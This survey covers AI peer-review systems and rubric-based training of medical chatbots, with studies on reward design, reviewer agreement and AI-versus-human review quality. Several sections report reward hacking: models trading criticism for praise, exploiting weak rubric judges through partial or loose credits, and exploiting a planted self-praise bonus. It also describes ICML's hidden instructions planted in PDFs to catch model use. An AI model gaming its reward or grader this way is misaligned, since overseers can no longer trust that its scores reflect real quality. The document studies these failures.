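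The rest of the reward consisted mainly of nine scores for the review's content, such as criticism, praise, suggestions and discussion of methods. Criticism was the only one of the nine that declined during training, and it tended to fall as agreement with the novelty assessment rose. Since all the parts had equal weight, the model could offset a lower score for criticism with a higher one for praise. Taechoyotin and Acuna say that each added reward achieved its purpose, but the version without either added reward scored 0.58 on novelty, while the full version scored 0.56. They tested the system on 234 papers, without human judges.

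Authors' replies are a more promising source of training data. When a referee complains that a method has only been tried on small datasets, the authors may promise an experiment on a large one, which shows what a useful suggestion would have been. *ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) matched about 40,000 complaints with the authors' answers. GPT-5.4 rewrote each pair as a diagnosis and a suggestion, phrased as if the referee had thought of both. The researchers trained a small model to imitate these rewrites, then trained it further against rubrics that GPT-5.4 had written for each complaint.

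Training with an individual rubric for each paper scored 73.4 for the overall quality of suggestions, compared with 62.8 for imitation alone and 61.0 for training with one rubric for all papers. Rubrics have their own failures, which are easier to see in medicine. Here, GPT-5.4 also scored the outputs during training and judged the final results, although people checked 200 cases and mostly agreed with it. They preferred the trained model's suggestions to those of the much larger GPT-5.1 slightly more often than not, and found the two about equally accurate.

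The revisions that authors agreed to make are a reasonable proxy for good advice only when the paper can be repaired. Ma and colleagues excluded disputes about novelty and flaws that no revision could fix, which are often the reasons for rejecting a paper. A model could score well on this reward by generating a request for one more experiment every time. The user also specifies which type of weakness to look for, so the model doesn't have to work out what is wrong. When Ma and colleagues named a weakness that the paper did not have, the model correctly reported no problem in 78.3% of cases and reported a nonexistent one in the rest.

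### How often two committees disagree

ReviewRL and ProReviewer reward a model for matching the average reviewer score, which makes sense only if reviewers judge papers consistently. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS tested this by sending about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 26%, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If each had accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would have disagreed about 37.5%, so the reviewing was better than chance, but not by much.

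The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report that the committees disagreed on about 23% of the papers, and that roughly half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review again. They also conclude that accepting fewer papers would make the results more arbitrary.

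Agreement between referees is no higher at journals. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average correlation between referees of the same manuscript was 0.34. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.17. Studies with more manuscripts tended to find less agreement.

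One referee's score has a reliability of 0.34. By the same calculation as in the clinicians' case, the average of three referees' scores has a reliability of 0.61, and a perfect model of the referees' shared opinion would correlate at most 0.78 with that average. ReviewRL's correlation of 0.63 is therefore closer to the limit than it seems. But Zeng and colleagues chose test papers whose average scores were spread evenly over the scale, and a wide spread raises correlations. It also makes the test easier by including papers with averages such as 2 or 9, which are only possible if the referees largely agreed. Referees may disagree by any amount about papers with an average near 5.5, which are the ones an editor needs the most help with.

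### What an average score leaves out

Referees can disagree because one of them was careless or because they value different things. Suppose two referees give a paper 6 and a third gives it 3 because she overlooked a control experiment in the appendix. Her score is an error, and adding more referees would reduce its effect on the average. In another case, a theorist and an experimentalist both read a paper carefully, but the theorist gives it 8 for an elegant proof and the experimentalist gives it 3 because it has no experiments. Their average is 5.5, the same as for a dull paper that received a 5 and a 6.

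ReviewRL's reward treats the two papers alike. With σ at 1, a model earns the full reward for giving the disputed paper 5.5, a score neither referee would defend, and only 0.04 for giving it either 8 or 3. The written review also gets worse, because having to justify a middling score encourages the model to mix mild praise with mild complaints when the real question is whether a proof is enough.

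The NeurIPS data cannot be used to determine how much of the disagreement comes from reviewers' mistakes and how much from their considered preferences. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence, who had chaired the 2014 conference, estimated that half of the variation in its scores was subjective. They separated each score into the paper's shared quality, the reviewer's general harshness and a remainder. The remainder includes both mistakes, such as overlooking an appendix, and considered preferences, such as favoring proofs. They advise against trying to remove the subjective part entirely.

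Discussion among referees could help separate oversights from differences in standards. A referee who missed a control experiment will probably raise her score when a colleague points it out. Discussion is less likely to change the score of an experimentalist who marked a paper down for having no experiments, since he already knew that. Developers could then train on the scores referees give after discussion, keeping them separate where referees still disagree. They would have to watch for referees who give way only to end the argument, and someone would have to decide what an editor should do when a model returns both an 8 and a 3 for the same paper.

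### What 82% accuracy means

*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) kept such viewpoints apart without training a model. It prompted an existing open model, gpt-oss-120b, to play different referees, including a theorist, an empiricist focused on experiments and a teacher focused on clear writing. Another copy of the model acted as the area chair, the senior researcher who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. This copy checked the referees' claims against the manuscript and a summary of related work before deciding.

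On 1,963 submissions to ICLR 2025, the combined system matched the conference's decision to accept or reject 81.8% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. The best single character in the main comparison, the theorist, reached 71.9%, and a majority vote of all the characters reached 75.1%. Prompting alone therefore came within about two points of the human figure, which sets a high standard for the trained systems.

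The human figure is higher than the 77% agreement between two entire committees at NeurIPS in 2021. This is odd, because one referee should not predict a decision better than a whole committee, but the referees in Sahu and colleagues' data had helped to make the decisions they were predicting. If three referees who knew nothing about a paper voted by tossing coins, and an area chair followed the majority, each referee would match the decision 75% of the time, because it would go against a referee only when both of the others did. An outsider who knew just as little and tossed a fourth coin would match it 50% of the time.

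This gives the human reviewers an advantage unrelated to judgement, so the model may compare better with them than the two figures suggest. But the choice of papers inflates both figures. Sahu and colleagues included every paper that ICLR had selected for a talk or a special mention, but only about a tenth of those accepted as ordinary posters. The top papers made up 66% of the accepted papers in the sample, compared with 16% at the conference. Half of the ordinary rejections were papers that their authors had withdrawn. The sample therefore lacked many of the borderline cases, on which committees disagree most.

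Accuracy here means agreement with one decision by one committee. Sahu and colleagues describe a paper that the area chair rejected even though all the human reviewers wanted to accept it. Some of the simulated referees also rejected it, for reasons similar to the area chair's. By this measure, those referees were right and all the human reviewers were wrong, but a different area chair might have accepted the paper.

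Sahu and colleagues found that their system was strong at checking facts and covering the literature, but weaker at judging new methods and theoretical contributions. This is plausible, though their main results do not include separate figures for these abilities. The results do show that the simulated referees became too lenient after reading a rebuttal written by another copy of the model, and accepted more papers that the conference had rejected. A model trained to match final decisions might learn to avoid this leniency, or it might learn that papers with confident rebuttals are usually accepted.

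### Citations as the alternative

A target that does not depend on the referees would avoid the circularity. Citations are the obvious candidate, because they record whether other scientists found a paper useful. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, first taught a model with 7 billion parameters to imitate reviews and then rewarded it for predicting citations. For a paper with c citations and a rating r from the model, the reward was

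10 − 1.8 × |r − min(10, c/5)|

plus 4 if the paper had more than 150 citations and the model had rated it at least 7. A paper with 50 citations or more thus deserves a 10. A careful study of a small problem that collects 10 citations deserves a 2, and a model that gives it an 8 gets the minimum reward.

The reward depends only on the rating, so the model could write anything in the review without affecting it. Rasool and colleagues did not systematically assess the text. When they compared their system with others, the models received only the title and abstract of each paper, so they cannot have learned from that to check whether the experiments support the conclusion.

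Rasool and colleagues were most interested in papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. Among the 1,000 most cited of these, the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.78 with citations, compared with 0.49 for the human scores. These numbers may be unreliable, because the paper reports two very different correlations for the model on the most cited accepted papers, 0.78 in one place and 0.43 in another.

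They also report that the model would have accepted 10.2% of the most cited rejected papers, compared with 1.8% under human scores. The model would still have missed about 90% of them, and the comparison is unfair to the humans because they had turned down every paper in it. The model may have done better partly because it gave higher scores overall. It rated the 1,000 papers about one point higher than people had, and it gave higher scores even to the least cited hundred, which averaged about six citations each. The useful figure would be how many forgettable papers an editor has to accept to rescue one important one.

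The papers it did rescue point to another problem, which is that a model can gain by favouring crowded subjects. Citations vary between subfields, and the reward doesn't adjust for that. The top example is MMBench, a test for models that handle both images and text, which people had rated 5.25 and the model rated 7.70. It went on to collect 1,618 citations, but nearly everyone who uses a benchmark cites it, whether or not it is a good test. The next papers concern breaking the safeguards of chatbots, training image-and-text models with human feedback, and improving prompts automatically. All were fashionable subjects in 2024. A model may also gain by favouring famous laboratories, if the abstract reveals which laboratory wrote the paper.

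Citations also take time to accumulate. Rasool and colleagues counted them in December 2025, when the newest papers in their dataset had had little time to be cited. They trained their model on older papers, so it learned what had been popular a few years earlier. A model trained this way will be least reliable on new subjects, where an editor would most like to know what will matter.

Rasool and colleagues could match only 2,365 of 10,253 rejected papers with a later publication, which leaves no citations to count for most rejected work. The unmatched papers may have been worthless, or their authors may have given up, or changed the title and abstract so much that the search failed. Even for the matched papers, citations are doubtful evidence that the referees were wrong. Authors usually revise a rejected paper before sending it elsewhere, often by fixing what the referees complained about,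 so the citations may be to a better paper than the one the referees saw.

Cortes and Lawrence followed the papers submitted to the 2014 conference for seven years. Higher-scoring papers tended to collect more citations among the rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, but not among the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones. If that holds more widely, a model trained on reviewers' scores could learn to screen out weak submissions but would learn little about which of the remaining papers are important. Citation counts may not reliably identify the important papers either, because acceptance at a well-known conference brings a paper readers, some of whom will cite it.

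## Scientific peer review: AI reviewers compared with human ones

ReviewRL and the other trained referees learned from archives of reviews and scores. The largest trials of AI peer review skipped that step. Their organisers took general models such as GPT-5 and Claude, gave them instructions for reviewing, and compared the results with human reviews. Developers had already trained these models on feedback, but mainly to make them helpful in general, and the organisers did not train them further on a conference's or journal's own reviews. The trials can therefore show how well a model reviews papers, but not that it learned to do so from referees' preferences. (The text these models first learned from probably included some public reviews.)

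### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) holds one of the largest conferences on AI. In the review round for its 2026 meeting, which ran from August to November 2025, all 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI review contained no score or recommendation, and it did not replace any human reviewer. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system was built. It produced all the reviews in less than a day, at a cost of less than $1 per paper. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, covered the cost with free credits.

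The team found that simply asking a model for a review gave poor results, so they split the work into stages. Software first converted each PDF into marked-up text, because GPT-5 misread equations and tables when given only the PDF. GPT-5 then looked for problems in five areas, one at a time: the paper's story (the gap it claims to fill, and whether the evidence supports its main claim), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code to check the mathematics and search the web for related published work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it. A citation checker and some manual checking found one error among the 1,356 references in 100 of the finished reviews, a real paper credited to the wrong venue.

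Authors and committee members could fill in a questionnaire about any review, human or AI, and rate their agreement with each statement from −2 to 2. These are the largest differences between the average ratings:

| Quality of the review | Advantage of AI reviews |
|---|---|
| Identified technical errors accurately | +0.67 |
| Raised points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggested useful changes to the presentation | +0.54 |
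| Suggested useful changes to the research design | +0.49 |
| Was thorough | +0.48 |
| Avoided wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoided technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Avoided overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

The survey drew 5,834 responses, but Biswas and colleagues give no response rate. Authors returned only 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, about one for every 40 papers, and those who answered may have had unusually strong opinions. Authors also supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rate all reviews more harshly than committee members do, this difference alone would make the human reviews look worse in the combined figures.

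Authors also favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. They may have had a reason unrelated to quality, since only the human reviews came with scores that could get their papers rejected.

Committee members were less sure that AI reviews could be used without human ones. About 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have struggled to catch, but 49% agreed that it had overlooked something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. The most frequent complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews were bad at judging a paper's novelty, significance and impact.

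Biswas and colleagues also tested whether the system could find the 783 weaknesses that a model had planted in 120 published papers, for example by removing an important comparison or breaking a derivation. A review passed only if it named the specific weakness.

| Planted weakness | Found with one prompt | Found by the full system | Sampled plants that both human checkers thought valid |
|---|---|---|---|
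| Story | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 43% | 64% | 22 of 35 |

The stages clearly helped, but when two people checked a sample of 35 planted weaknesses, both considered only 22 to be errors that a reviewer should report, so some of the system's misses were probably reasonable omissions. The significance stage alone found 53% of the planted problems with significance, more than the finished review reported, so the system lost some of them when it combined its notes.

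No human reviewers took this test. The nearest comparison is an earlier experiment at a machine learning conference, in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw. GPT-4 could find some flaws of that kind. Reviewers at a busy conference may not be looking for inserted flaws, but the comparison is still relevant because an AI reviewer would replace them.

### AI reviews against paid experts

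RapidPeer, a service that began at Harvard, pays outside experts to review academics' drafts before journal submission. It asks them to read the entire paper, write at least a page and a half, and help the author revise, without considering whether a particular journal should accept it. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used all 124 eligible papers the service had received since 2019 and 134 human reviews of them. Most of the authors who answered a survey rated their reviews highly, so these reviews set a much higher standard for comparison than those of the average conference referee.

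Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice. For one review, it had the manuscript and the same guidelines as the human reviewers, with no web access. For the other, it had a custom prompt and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per paper. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, compared the AI and human reviews and preferred the AI review in every pair.

Three former editors of leading journals also judged ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews, without knowing that one review in each pair came from a model. They preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements (87%), according to *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026). The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews and cited no invented sources.

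King, who directs the institute that runs rapidPeer, told Times Higher Education that he had expected the study to provide a good justification for human reviewing, the opposite of what it found. He now expects the service to change what it does.

Models can prefer text written by other models, so GPT-5.5's verdict needs some independent support. King and Worthington found that the AI reviews kept their advantage when the human reviews were rewritten in the AI's style, and also in a separate comparison of reviews of similar length. Style and length are therefore unlikely explanations. But Claude may tend to cover every possible point, and GPT-5.5 may tend to favor reviews that do. Rewriting the human reviews doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't add the minor points that the reviewers chose to leave out.

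The editors provide that support, but they were few and their 30 verdicts covered only ten pairs of reviews. Three verdicts on the same pair are not independent evidence about three papers. Only four verdicts went against the AI review, so it must have won a majority in at least eight pairs. Winning eight of ten gives a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 97% for its success rate across all such papers, while winning all ten gives 69% to 100%. The editors' verdicts make it likely that AI reviews are often better than these human ones, but the true rate could be far from 87%.

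The finding about incorrect claims seems to contradict the AAAI survey, in which respondents thought the AI reviews made more technical errors than the human ones, but both results can be right. King and Worthington checked claims against the manuscripts, whereas the AAAI respondents gave their impressions, and Claude Opus 4.8 is a newer model than GPT-5. A review can also be entirely accurate and still spend most of its length on unimportant points.

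King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers. An author who receives twenty correct suggestions from a model and six from a human expert might spend a month on the model's easiest fifteen and never get to the assumption that undermines her main result. To test whether the reviews improve papers, rapidPeer could randomly send each author either the model's review or the human expert's, then ask editors to compare the revised papers without knowing which review each author had seen.

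### Two medical journals

Earlier comparisons on journal manuscripts have had mixed results. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok compared human reviewers' reports on 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open* with reviews by ChatGPT. According to King and Worthington's summary, the human reviewers did better, raising more detailed and more varied points. *Just Ask the Model*, a paper on using language models to evaluate research, reports that the AI reviews also focused less on interpretation and originality. Rajakumar and colleagues concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight and critical judgement.

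At a cardiology journal, AI reviews mostly scored higher than human ones. In *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026), Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini reviewed 40 manuscripts, half of which the journal had accepted and half rejected. Two investigators rewrote all the human and AI reviews in the same format to hide their origin, and two editors scored them on seven qualities. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. Zancanaro and colleagues report a significant AI advantage on five of the seven qualities, but their figures also show one on a sixth, comprehension of the manuscript.

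The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. An editor who scores a review for balance and precision is likely to reward a well-organised report, while someone who catalogues the points raised will notice when every report repeats the same five points. The studies also used different models and prompts, which the AAAI trial suggests matter a great deal.

Zancanaro and colleagues also compared the reviewers' recommendations with the journal's decisions. The AI matched 27 of 40 decisions (67.5%). The majority of the human reviewers matched 23 of 32 (71.9%), after the researchers excluded eight manuscripts on which the humans had split evenly. The sample is too small to establish that the AI reviews are "non-inferior", as Zancanaro and colleagues call them. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 26 percentage points in the humans' favour to 17 in the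 AI's.

As in the ReviewerToo comparison, the human reviewers had an advantage because the editors had read their reviews before deciding. The AI's recommendation matched a human reviewer's in 87% of comparisons, although each matched the journal's decision only about 68% of the time. If the AI and the human reviewers had differed from the journal independently, they would have agreed with each other only about 56% of the time. So they mostly disagreed with the editors on the same manuscripts.

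These departures may not have been mistakes. All 40 manuscripts have since been published, including the 20 the journal rejected, so rejection there did not mean a paper was unpublishable. Zancanaro and colleagues nevertheless treat agreement with the editor as the most important measure.

Preliminary data from the BMJ's own journals also favour AI reviews, though on a very small sample. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues had one editor rate 25 AI reviews and 10 human ones of five submissions. The AI reviews averaged 4.1 on a five-point scale for identifying strengths and weaknesses, and the human reviews averaged 2.7. The full study will cover 200 submissions.

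### The rules on AI at ICML 2026

Human reviewers now use language models too, which makes it harder to compare them with AI reviewers. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried two sets of rules. One banned reviewers from using language models at all. The other let them use the models to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper or draft a review. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report the effects of randomly moving 1,686 papers to the stricter rules, out of 16,877 whose authors had accepted either set of rules.

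The decisions hardly changed. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers it had moved and 26.5% of the others, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews under the looser rules were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly better, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. But when the researchers compared reviews of the same paper by reviewers randomly assigned to different rules, they found no difference in quality.

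In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser rules reported at least one prohibited use. The organisers had also hidden instructions in the PDFs that told any model to include two particular phrases in its output. This caught only about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban, because it worked only if a reviewer gave the file to a model and kept both phrases. The conference rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers it caught this way.

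The breaches limit what the experiment can show about AI itself. Suppose the ban changed the behaviour of one reviewer in five, and that using a model raised a reviewer's score by 0.2 points. The average score would then move by only 0.04, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. Kim and colleagues argue that the rules did change behaviour, since a detector classified more reviews as human-written under the ban. They conclude that breaches alone cannot explain the near-zero effects. That argument holds for large effects, but breaches could still have hidden small ones. Because even the looser rules left the judgement to the reviewer, the experiment provides little evidence about a model that reviews papers on its own.

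The area chairs tended to rate a review 0.20 points higher if it was 1,000 characters longer, and adjusting for length halved the small advantage of reviews under the looser rules. Longer reviews may be better, but in a 2022 NeurIPS experiment, evaluators preferred reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information. A reward model trained on such ratings would probably learn to reward padding.

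### Ngo's forecast and three ways to judge it

The AI researcher Richard Ngo predicted that neural networks would do better than most peer reviewers by the end of 2025. On Manifold, a prediction site where people bet play money, traders gave this a 73% chance in August 2025. The market couldn't independently test the prediction, because its creator, Jacob Pfau, planned to ask Ngo himself in January 2026 whether it had come true. If Ngo didn't answer, Pfau would use his own estimate.

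The rules of Pfau's market, *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025*, are still useful because they separate two abilities that people often treat as one. Ngo was to compare AI with the median reviewer at a recent ICLR conference on two tests: whether people who did not know the source preferred the AI's reviews, and whether the AI was good at spotting important errors. If he thought AI had passed one test and failed the other, the market would resolve at 50%.

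The forecast looks roughly right about preference. In the AAAI survey in late 2025, respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on most criteria. The respondents were self-selected and AAAI is a different conference from ICLR, but the two draw on much the same community. King and Worthington's editors later preferred AI reviews even to those of paid experts, although they were judging a newer model. The best human reviewers are harder to match. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had scientists judge each criticism in a set of reviews, and GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of the papers.

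The evidence on errors is less direct. The AAAI system found 64% of the weaknesses planted to test it, and in the earlier experiment one human review in 79 found the flaw, but the flaws and papers were different. A fair test would give both kinds of reviewer the same manuscripts and the same amount of warning, and would include serious errors that are rare in practice. One trader compared peer review to airport security, where a machine that always answered "no bomb" would be right nearly every time and still be useless. Pfau replied that his question was about ordinary papers, on which most reviewers are not very good. Both positions are reasonable, since an AI reviewer could easily do as well as most human reviewers on ordinary papers and still miss rare, serious errors.

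Pfau's rules leave out a third test, whether AI reviews lead to sound decisions. ReviewerToo came within about two points of human reviewers at matching ICLR's decisions, and the cardiology reviews were not measurably different from human ones, but neither result shows that the decisions were good. A review that judges prefer also may not help an editor decide. One reviewer might send three pages of accurate suggestions, while another writes one line saying that the control group was accidentally given the drug. Judges scoring for thoroughness and constructive advice could easily prefer the longer review, even though the shorter one gives the editor the reason to reject the paper.

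### Should a human editor still decide?

Turner accepts that models may now be better than people at helping authors improve a paper. But he thinks somebody accountable has to decide whether a sound paper is important enough for a particular journal to publish, because that is a judgement about what a field should read. King raised a related worry, asking Times Higher Education whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be "deciding what's good science".

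Respondents to the AAAI survey thought the AI reviews were weakest on novelty and significance, which supports this division of labour. The lack of any outcome that would show whether a model had chosen the right papers also supports it. If a journal's choices are partly a matter of taste, readers can at least argue with a human editor, and the publisher can replace that editor.

The reply is that the existing system doesn't work nearly as well as this defence implies. In *What's next for machine learning peer review?*, Wilder writes that most of the reviews he receives as a NeurIPS area chair give him little help in deciding whether to accept a paper. He believes that current models assess soundness better than the average reviewer, though not better than the best. After ICML 2026, an editor can't assume that a review under a human name contains only human judgement. And accountability does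 little for quality if the editor has no time to check anything and signs what the reviewers recommend.

This is a stronger argument for replacing many of the reviewers than for replacing the editor. King and Worthington would keep an editor. In the arrangement they consider most realistic, some journals would stop routinely using human reviews. An author would run the paper through the journal's official prompt and submit the AI review with a reply to it. The editor would read both, possibly with a second AI review from a private prompt, and call in human reviewers only when necessary.

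Wilder would go further and judge soundness separately from importance. Models would certify that a paper's methods are sound. Individual researchers would then train models to recommend the papers they find important, and readers would choose whose recommendations to follow. He proposes this partly because he fears that a few models would impose one taste on a whole field. The proposal would also avoid the problem of the 60/40 referees, since each model would learn one person's preferences and nobody would have to average them. But it depends on whether researchers can teach a model their taste, which Wilder thinks is likely with some investment but has not tested.

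According to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editor-in-chief's account of the pressures on journals, the journal *NEJM AI* plans to reach decisions within seven days by considering three opinions, from an associate editor, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. The editor is most useful when both models are wrong, but if they make the same mistake, the editor will have to overrule two confident, well-written reviews.

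## Medicine: physicians' rubrics and later outcomes

Medicine offers more to learn from than journal review, where an editor usually has only other people's opinions to show whether a referee was right. A physician judging a chatbot's advice can list what a good answer should contain, and developers can train a model on that list. A biopsy may later confirm a radiologist's reading of a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and developers can train on the biopsy results without needing the radiologist's opinion.

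### A physician's judgement as a checklist

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has had a headache since he fell two days ago, and that he takes a blood thinner. A physician might write three criteria for the answer:

- It tells him to go to an emergency department today (5 points).
- It explains that blood thinners make bleeding in the brain more likely (3 points).
- It asks whether he has vomited or felt confused since the fall (2 points).

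This list is a rubric. An LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs, checks whether the answer meets each criterion. The rubric records some of the physician's reasons, which a choice between two answers would leave out.

HealthBench, a test of medical advice from 2025, has a separate rubric for each of its 5,000 conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria, and a language model does the grading. Some criteria carry negative points because they describe mistakes, such as listing a hormonal contraceptive among the non-hormonal ones. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the scoring rule:

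score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

The physician might add a 4-point penalty for recommending ibuprofen, which also makes bleeding more likely. An answer that meets the first two criteria but recommends ibuprofen would then score (5 + 3 − 4) / 10 = 0.4.

Physicians don't always agree on whether an answer meets a criterion, which limits how closely any judge can match them. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several models' decisions with about 3,200 pass-or-fail decisions by medical experts. They measured agreement by averaging the F1 scores for passes and fails. The best models reached about 81%, and GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, reached 76%. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the best models agreed with the experts about as well as human graders agreed with each other in earlier studies, including HealthBench's own.

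That agreement is only about grading. Physicians may also disagree about what belongs on the list and how many points each item deserves, and a finished rubric doesn't show this disagreement. Whoever gives 5 points to emergency care and 2 to the question about vomiting decides for everyone, much as a lab does when it fits one reward model to the judgments of referees who split 60/40.

### Turning the rubric into a reward

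Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model as well as to test it. Their reward for an answer is the share of the available weight that it earns:

reward = Σ (wⱼ × cⱼ) / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge thinks the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. If the answer to the man with the headache meets the first two criteria and not the third, the reward is

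(5 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 0) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.8

Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between long and short rubrics. The model being trained wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. Reinforcement learning then made the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

GPT-4o wrote rubrics for 20,000 medical questions from reference answers, because paying physicians to write them would have cost too much. Each rubric had 7 to 20 criteria. GPT-4o labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They phrased pitfalls so that an answer earned points for avoiding the mistake. In another version, the judge was given the whole rubric and produced a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than adding up fixed weights.

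HealthBench let researchers compare these machine-written rubrics with physicians' own. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 of its conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's score, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| A judge's score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
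| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |

The physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model derived from a good reference answer. Using expert judgement this way would take much less of physicians' time, since a physician could approve one answer and let a model write the rubric. But rubrics the model wrote without the reference answer lost most of their advantage. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat scoring against a reference answer, but their table shows a lead of 0.3 points.

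In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini also graded the final test, so some of the gain may come from features that this judge scores highly. That is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because on multiple-choice science questions with known answers, a version trained on science rubrics also scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's plain scores.

### When the judge misreads the rubric

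Mahmoud and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, measured how much of this kind of gain is real. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) used the same rubrics to grade the trained model's answers to 300 test questions. The panel's grades did not affect the training.

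The researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the previous check and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits three criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2, and all three panel models reject the one weighted 3, the rate is 3/10, or 30%.

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
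|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

Late in medical training, nearly two-thirds of the apparent progress under the weak judge came from credits that no panel member approved. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern, so it was not limited to small models. The figures are conservative in one respect, because one approving vote from the panel was enough to count a credit as correct. The share of errors among new credits may have risen partly because real improvements were running out.

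Training against the weak judge raised the model's HealthBench score from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, but the score then slipped to 27.7% by step 450, a loss of about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. The reward from the weak judge kept rising almost to the end, so a developer who watched only the reward would have had no reason to stop training.

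The two judges differed less on the untrained model's answers. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%, and GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited criteria about twice as often. Across all the training runs, however, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits, because training favours answers that the judge wrongly credits.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrong credits by type. In 36%, the judge had accepted part of a criterion as the whole. For instance, if a criterion requires the answer to recommend emergency care and warn against driving there, the judge might credit an answer that only recommends the care. In another 35%, the judge had credited something the answer only implied, or a recommendation without the reason the criterion required. The remaining 29% were loose matches, such as accepting "see your doctor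 if it gets worse" when the criterion requires emergency care today. The strong judge made fewer mistakes, but the mix was the same.

Judges can also favor features unrelated to the rubric. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced such a bias to observe how a model learns to exploit it. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on HealthBench and added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer showed a chosen feature. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training. Training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4, but training with a bonus for praising its own answer lowered it to 36.1.

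That bonus was large and deliberate, so the experiment does not estimate how much damage real judges cause. Some other features did less harm, and a bonus for a particular format on HealthBench produced no exploitation. Wang and colleagues found that a model discovered a feature sooner if that feature already tended to appear in good answers. Many good answers look thorough, so a judge's preference for thorough-looking answers might be among the first biases that a medical model exploits.

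### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a perfect judge would miss errors that the rubric doesn't cover. The physician's first version of the rubric has three criteria, and none mentions ibuprofen. An answer that sends the man to an emergency department and explains the risk of bleeding scores 0.8, whether or not it also makes the dangerous suggestion of taking ibuprofen in the meantime.

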